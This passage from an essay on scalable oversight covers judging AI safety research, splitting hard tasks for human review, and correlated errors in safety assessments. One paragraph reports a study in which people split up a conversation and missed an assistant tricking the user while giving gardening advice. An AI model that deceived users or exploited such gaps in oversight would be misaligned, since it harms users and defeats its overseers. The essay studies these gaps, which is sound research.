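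Bowkis and colleagues worry most about AI safety research, the same work that Leike hoped people could judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement of such research directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

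The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time with the most reasoning effort, but only 48% with low effort. Most others were close to 50%, including some that were at the frontier on other tests. With 92 pairs, each result could easily be off by ten points. Fable 5 was the only model that did better with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

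Some of the errors look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

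The estimate for people is 77%, but it describes only the clearest cases. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and some found that they had misread a proposal. After this, agreement was 68% among the judgements they felt strongly confident about. Keeping only pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart raised agreement further.

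A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. More time might improve both results.

The larger limitation is that nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A model that disagrees with the researchers therefore gets the same score whether the mistake is its own or theirs. *TASTE* measures whether AI can stand in for human judges of research, but the 53% is more relevant to whether good research is easy to recognise. It suggests that a quick reading isn't enough, even for people who do such research themselves.

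### What would settle the question

As far as outsiders know, AI companies have not yet had to rely on an answer to this question. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) wrote in October that there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. Their claim was one sentence in a review of earlier work, and companies don't publish everything they do. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", but that was part of a research project.

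Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before the output is too difficult for experts to understand. Leike's own figures show how this could happen. If a paper takes 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, one person can review about 83 papers in the time it takes to write one. If AI agents produced more than 83 papers per reviewer in that time, the reviewers would fall behind, even though reviewing a paper is easier than writing one.

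A better test of Leike's claim would give judges all the relevant material, ask them to evaluate work they lack the skill to produce, and check their judgements against a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Chip design would suit such a test. Engineers who have never designed a processor could choose between two designs with help from AI critics, experienced designers could choose without it, and testing the manufactured chips would show which design was better. If Leike is right, the first group should be nearly as accurate as the second. If Wentworth is right, people's accuracy should depend mainly on how well they could design a chip themselves, whatever help they have. The researchers would then have to repeat the test with designs from a system trained to win these judges' approval.

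Baig and colleagues' proposals could provide a similar test if someone carried out both experiments in each pair. That may now be affordable, since AI agents ran the five-day project on weak teachers for about $18,000. But if one experiment worked and the other failed for an interesting reason, researchers could still disagree about which had done more to make future AI systems safe.

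## Can hard tasks be split into parts that people can judge?

People who can't judge a whole design may still be able to judge its parts. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling depend on this, and so does debate when the argument is long.

### The case for splitting

Christiano and colleagues defend splitting with the example of choosing between two transit plans. A single copy of a model can only make a snap judgement about which plan is better. A person who has several copies look into different considerations, and then weighs their findings, needs to judge only slightly better than the single copy.

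Sceptics accept that many tasks split well. In a car factory, for example, nobody needs to know how to build a whole car. But they argue that oversight needs nearly every important task to split fully into parts that people can judge. If people can judge 99 of a plan's 100 parts, whether the plan is any good may still depend on the remaining one.

Some of a plan's value may also lie between its parts. Suppose a city is considering two tram lines, with these yearly benefits and costs in millions:

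| | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| North line alone | 4 | 5 |
| East line alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both lines | 14 | 10 |

Someone who judges the two tram lines one at a time rejects both, although the city would gain from building them together. The extra benefit comes from riders who change between the lines, so it exists only if both are built. Asking about the pair as well solves the problem here. But ten possible lines form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 groups of two or more, and a crowded central station can affect all ten lines at once.

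Christiano and colleagues split the comparison by usefulness, cost and risk instead of by line. Each question then covers the whole network, so nobody overlooks the riders who change lines. But forecasting how many people will use the network is still a question about the whole network. A simulator may answer it. Without one, the person has to find another way to divide the question, which may require much of the understanding that splitting was supposed to make unnecessary.

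### Judging an argument one step at a time

In an early experiment, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge something when each of them sees only a fragment of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument.

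Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was. A claim passed only if every step passed, so a single weak step was enough to reject it. The researchers collected 2,722 judgements, with these results:

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
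| Subclaims and quotations, one step each | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The judges rarely accepted a false claim, but they also rejected most of the true ones. The figures make the method look better than it is because the researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the data. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the choice of pass mark greatly affected the results, and with a more ordinary one the accuracy in the last row fell to 59%. The gap between the last two rows is also too small to show that the extra level of splitting helped.

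One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers. The whole review made clear that they were immature adults, since one of them had finished college. But the clues were scattered, so no quotation short enough for the experiment refuted the claim. True claims could fail for a similar reason, as when a whole paragraph might show that Ebert liked a film but no single sentence did.

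Ought expected larger trees of claims to capture such nuances and planned further experiments. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain_Evans, 2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked whether there would be more.

### Summarising books nobody has time to read

OpenAI tried splitting tasks on a much larger scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). It trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. Software cut each book into about 200 sections. The model summarised every section, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

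People wrote example summaries and compared summaries from the model, and these comparisons were used to train a reward model, as in RLHF. Judges needed to read only the few pages or summaries that the model had worked from. Reading the entire book would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average and often read like a list of events.

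Some of the errors arose at the lowest level, in the summaries of individual passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model summarised the passage as a marriage proposal. Splitting also loses themes that build up slowly. If every sign of growing resentment is too minor for its chapter's summary, the book's summary won't mention resentment.

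Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step because they contained the errors of every step below. The judges couldn't prevent this because they were told to compare each summary only with the text the model had received, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. If one of those mentioned a marriage proposal, the judge had to treat it as part of the story, even if it wasn't in the book. Wu and colleagues thought that letting judges consult the book might have reduced the build-up of errors, but this would have complicated the work, and their models could read only a little text at a time.

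The experiment shows that people can train a model on a task too long for them to check, with useful results. It is weaker evidence about tasks that are too difficult for them, because a person with a weekend to read the book could have noticed the dance.

### Newer tests with models and people

Current models can read a whole novel at once, but they still make more mistakes as a text gets longer. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied when it helps to divide a long text among several copies of a model. They separated the possible losses into three factors:

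share of the ideal score kept = share kept by the split × share kept by the combining × share kept by the workers

If each factor is 90%, the system gets 73% of the ideal score.

Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one worker is given 3 and 5 while another is given 4 and 9. The answer is 4. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in its own part, the reports are 5 and 9, and the answer is lost. The combined reports would include it if each worker instead reported its two smallest numbers. Splitting a task well depends on knowing what information the final step will need.

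In the experiments, splitting helped with finding numbers, answering questions and summarising, and a weaker model that read the text in pieces often beat a stronger one that read it all at once. Splitting failed when the task was to identify an unnamed speaker from a long script, because the clues in different parts made sense only together. Xu, Zhu and colleagues call this the "silo effect", and better workers can't overcome it.

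These experiments measured whether splitting helps AI models answer questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting with people involved. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts, answered them, and asked a person for help with the parts it was unsure about. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised accuracy by 25 points for questions about long stories, 18 points for very hard academic questions and 10 points for web research, but accuracy fell by 42 points for graduate-level science questions. The test had only 122 questions across eight collections, so each of these changes is based on only a few answers.

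The method gave no improvement when people had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini had split up the subject of the conversation. If the assistant was giving gardening advice while trying to trick the user, the parts were about gardening and none covered the trick. The list of parts was incomplete, like the one in the chip example that left out the security report, but here an AI model wrote the list.

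*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tried to prevent this by having the model explain how each part related to the overall goal. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour. With splitting, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions the model got right on its own, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those the model got wrong. People agreed with the model more often whether or not it was right, so they caught fewer of the errors that oversight is meant to catch.

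The study doesn't establish that splitting caused this, and the way the model presented the parts may have caused it. On one collection, the model had already filled in answers to 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of doing their own. Hiding those answers might help, but people would then have much more to do.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, which is to hand over part of a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. This rule would let a helper count the homes within ten minutes' walk of a tram stop, but not judge whether people would feel safe waiting there at night.

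### When errors grow and when they shrink

Even if people can judge every part, they will sometimes be wrong, and the effect on the final answer depends on how the parts combine. A tree like the earlier one for the transit question has four parts to each question and 4,096 questions at the bottom. Suppose an answer is right only if all four of its parts are right, and 0.1% of the bottom answers are wrong, independently of one another. One level up, about 0.4% are wrong. After six levels, the final answer is wrong 98% of the time.

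Now suppose that each answer survives any one mistake and fails only if at least two of its four parts are wrong. An error rate of 10% at the bottom shrinks to about 5% after one level, 1.5% after two and 0.1% after three, but an error rate of 30% grows to 35%, 43% and then 58%. Splitting therefore makes the final answer more reliable than the judgements at the bottom only if their error rate is below about 23%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues required stable arguments in their version of debate to avoid the first kind of tree.

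Each level can also add errors. In the puzzles of Christiano and colleagues, accuracy dropped slightly from one level to the next because a harder question needed several correct subanswers. That drop included no errors from combining the subanswers, because a program did this without mistakes. If a person combined them wrongly 2% of the time, the final answer would be wrong about 2% of the time even if every subanswer were correct.

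Shared errors don't shrink in this way. If a cost estimate adds up 4,096 items of equal size, and each is typically off by 20% in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 0.3%. But if every estimator is too optimistic and puts each item 20% too low, the total is also 20% too low. Splitting can still help with systematic errors if people are less biased about the parts than about the whole. For example, someone who is too enthusiastic about monorails to judge a proposal for one may still judge the price of its concrete sensibly.

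A large tree may also introduce systematic errors. Someone who combines several answers will tend to rely on the most convincing one, and a wrong answer can be more convincing than a right one. If this happens at every level, the claims that reach the top have been repeatedly selected for persuasiveness, even if everyone involved was honest.

### Ten studies with one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine judgements that are both uncertain and related to one another. When a debate splits a claim into steps of a deductive argument, the judgements are easy to combine because the claim is true if every step is. They are harder to combine in an overall assessment of whether an AI system is safe, because each judgement is a probability and the judgements may be wrong for the same reasons.

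Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new AI system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is false, which would make every study wrong. Then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%, even though each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Adding ten more studies based on the same theory would not lower the chance that they are all wrong below 5%.

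Splitting the assessment into ten questions, one per study, would not reveal this. Ten judges could each correctly answer "90% likely to be right" in both cases. Someone who knew nothing about how the studies were related could conclude only that the chance of all ten being wrong is at most 10%, which is no better than with a single study.

The correlation between errors in this example is not unusually strong. The errors of any two of the ten studies have a correlation of 0.47, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and an AI model, and 0.60 between those of two AI models from different companies. Copies of a single model would presumably make even more similar errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AIs that do research share training data and often weights,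 that their human reviewers share biases, and that the whole field shares methods.

One remedy is to add an eleventh question about what the studies have in common. This works for shared assumptions that somebody recognises, such as two studies' reliance on the same measuring technique. But checking every pair of studies can miss a connection among three. Suppose studies A, B and C each have an even chance of being wrong, and C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong. Any two look unrelated, yet the chance that all three are wrong is one in four, instead of the one in eight it would be if their errors were independent.

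Bowkis and colleagues mention other remedies. Engineers who assess the safety of machinery can draw up a network of which pieces of evidence depend on which. An AI agent could select a few key studies, leaving less to combine, but people would have to trust its selection. It could instead run a few new studies that capture what the whole collection found, and a second agent could test them by trying to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. But if all the original studies rest on a false theory, the new ones could pass that test and still be wrong.

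The objection is stronger against debate than against iterated amplification, which doesn't prescribe how to combine the parts. The person can ask about shared assumptions and discount the evidence accordingly. But they then have to make the kind of difficult judgement about the whole that splitting was meant to spare them. Bowkis and colleagues also expect some parts to remain matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on one AI model shows about another. They still consider splitting useful wherever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and regard it as an open question how often that is true of safety research.

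### A test on real bus networks

Bowkis and colleagues propose a kind of test in which the answers became known only after the AI model's training data ends. Recent redesigns of city bus networks would suit it. Researchers could collect several dozen plans, along with records of passenger numbers, running costs and delays over the following two years. Since each city built only one plan, the judges would forecast how well it worked instead of comparing it with another.

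Three groups of people without training in transport could make these forecasts, each with the same AI model and the same total working time. The first group would judge the whole plan. The second would see only fragments and pass their answers up a tree to be combined. The third would do the same, except that whoever combined the answers could also read the whole plan. Experienced planners would provide a standard for comparison.

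Once the results were known, the researchers could replace the answers at the bottom of the tree with the true figures and have people combine them again. If the forecasts became much better, the errors came from the answers to the parts, and better helpers might correct them. If the forecasts hardly changed, something essential was lost in splitting the task or combining the answers, as the sceptics expect.

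The same records could test how people combine related risks. Suppose each of ten networks has a 30% chance of missing its passenger target. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least eight miss is about 0.16%. If there is a 15% chance that a rise in home working makes all ten miss, the chance that at least eight miss is at least 15%. The researchers could check which figure each group's forecasts were closer to, but one set of ten networks would provide little evidence about which was right. Shocks that hit every city are rare, so this part of the test would need records from many years, and an AI model's training data may include accounts of the older cases.
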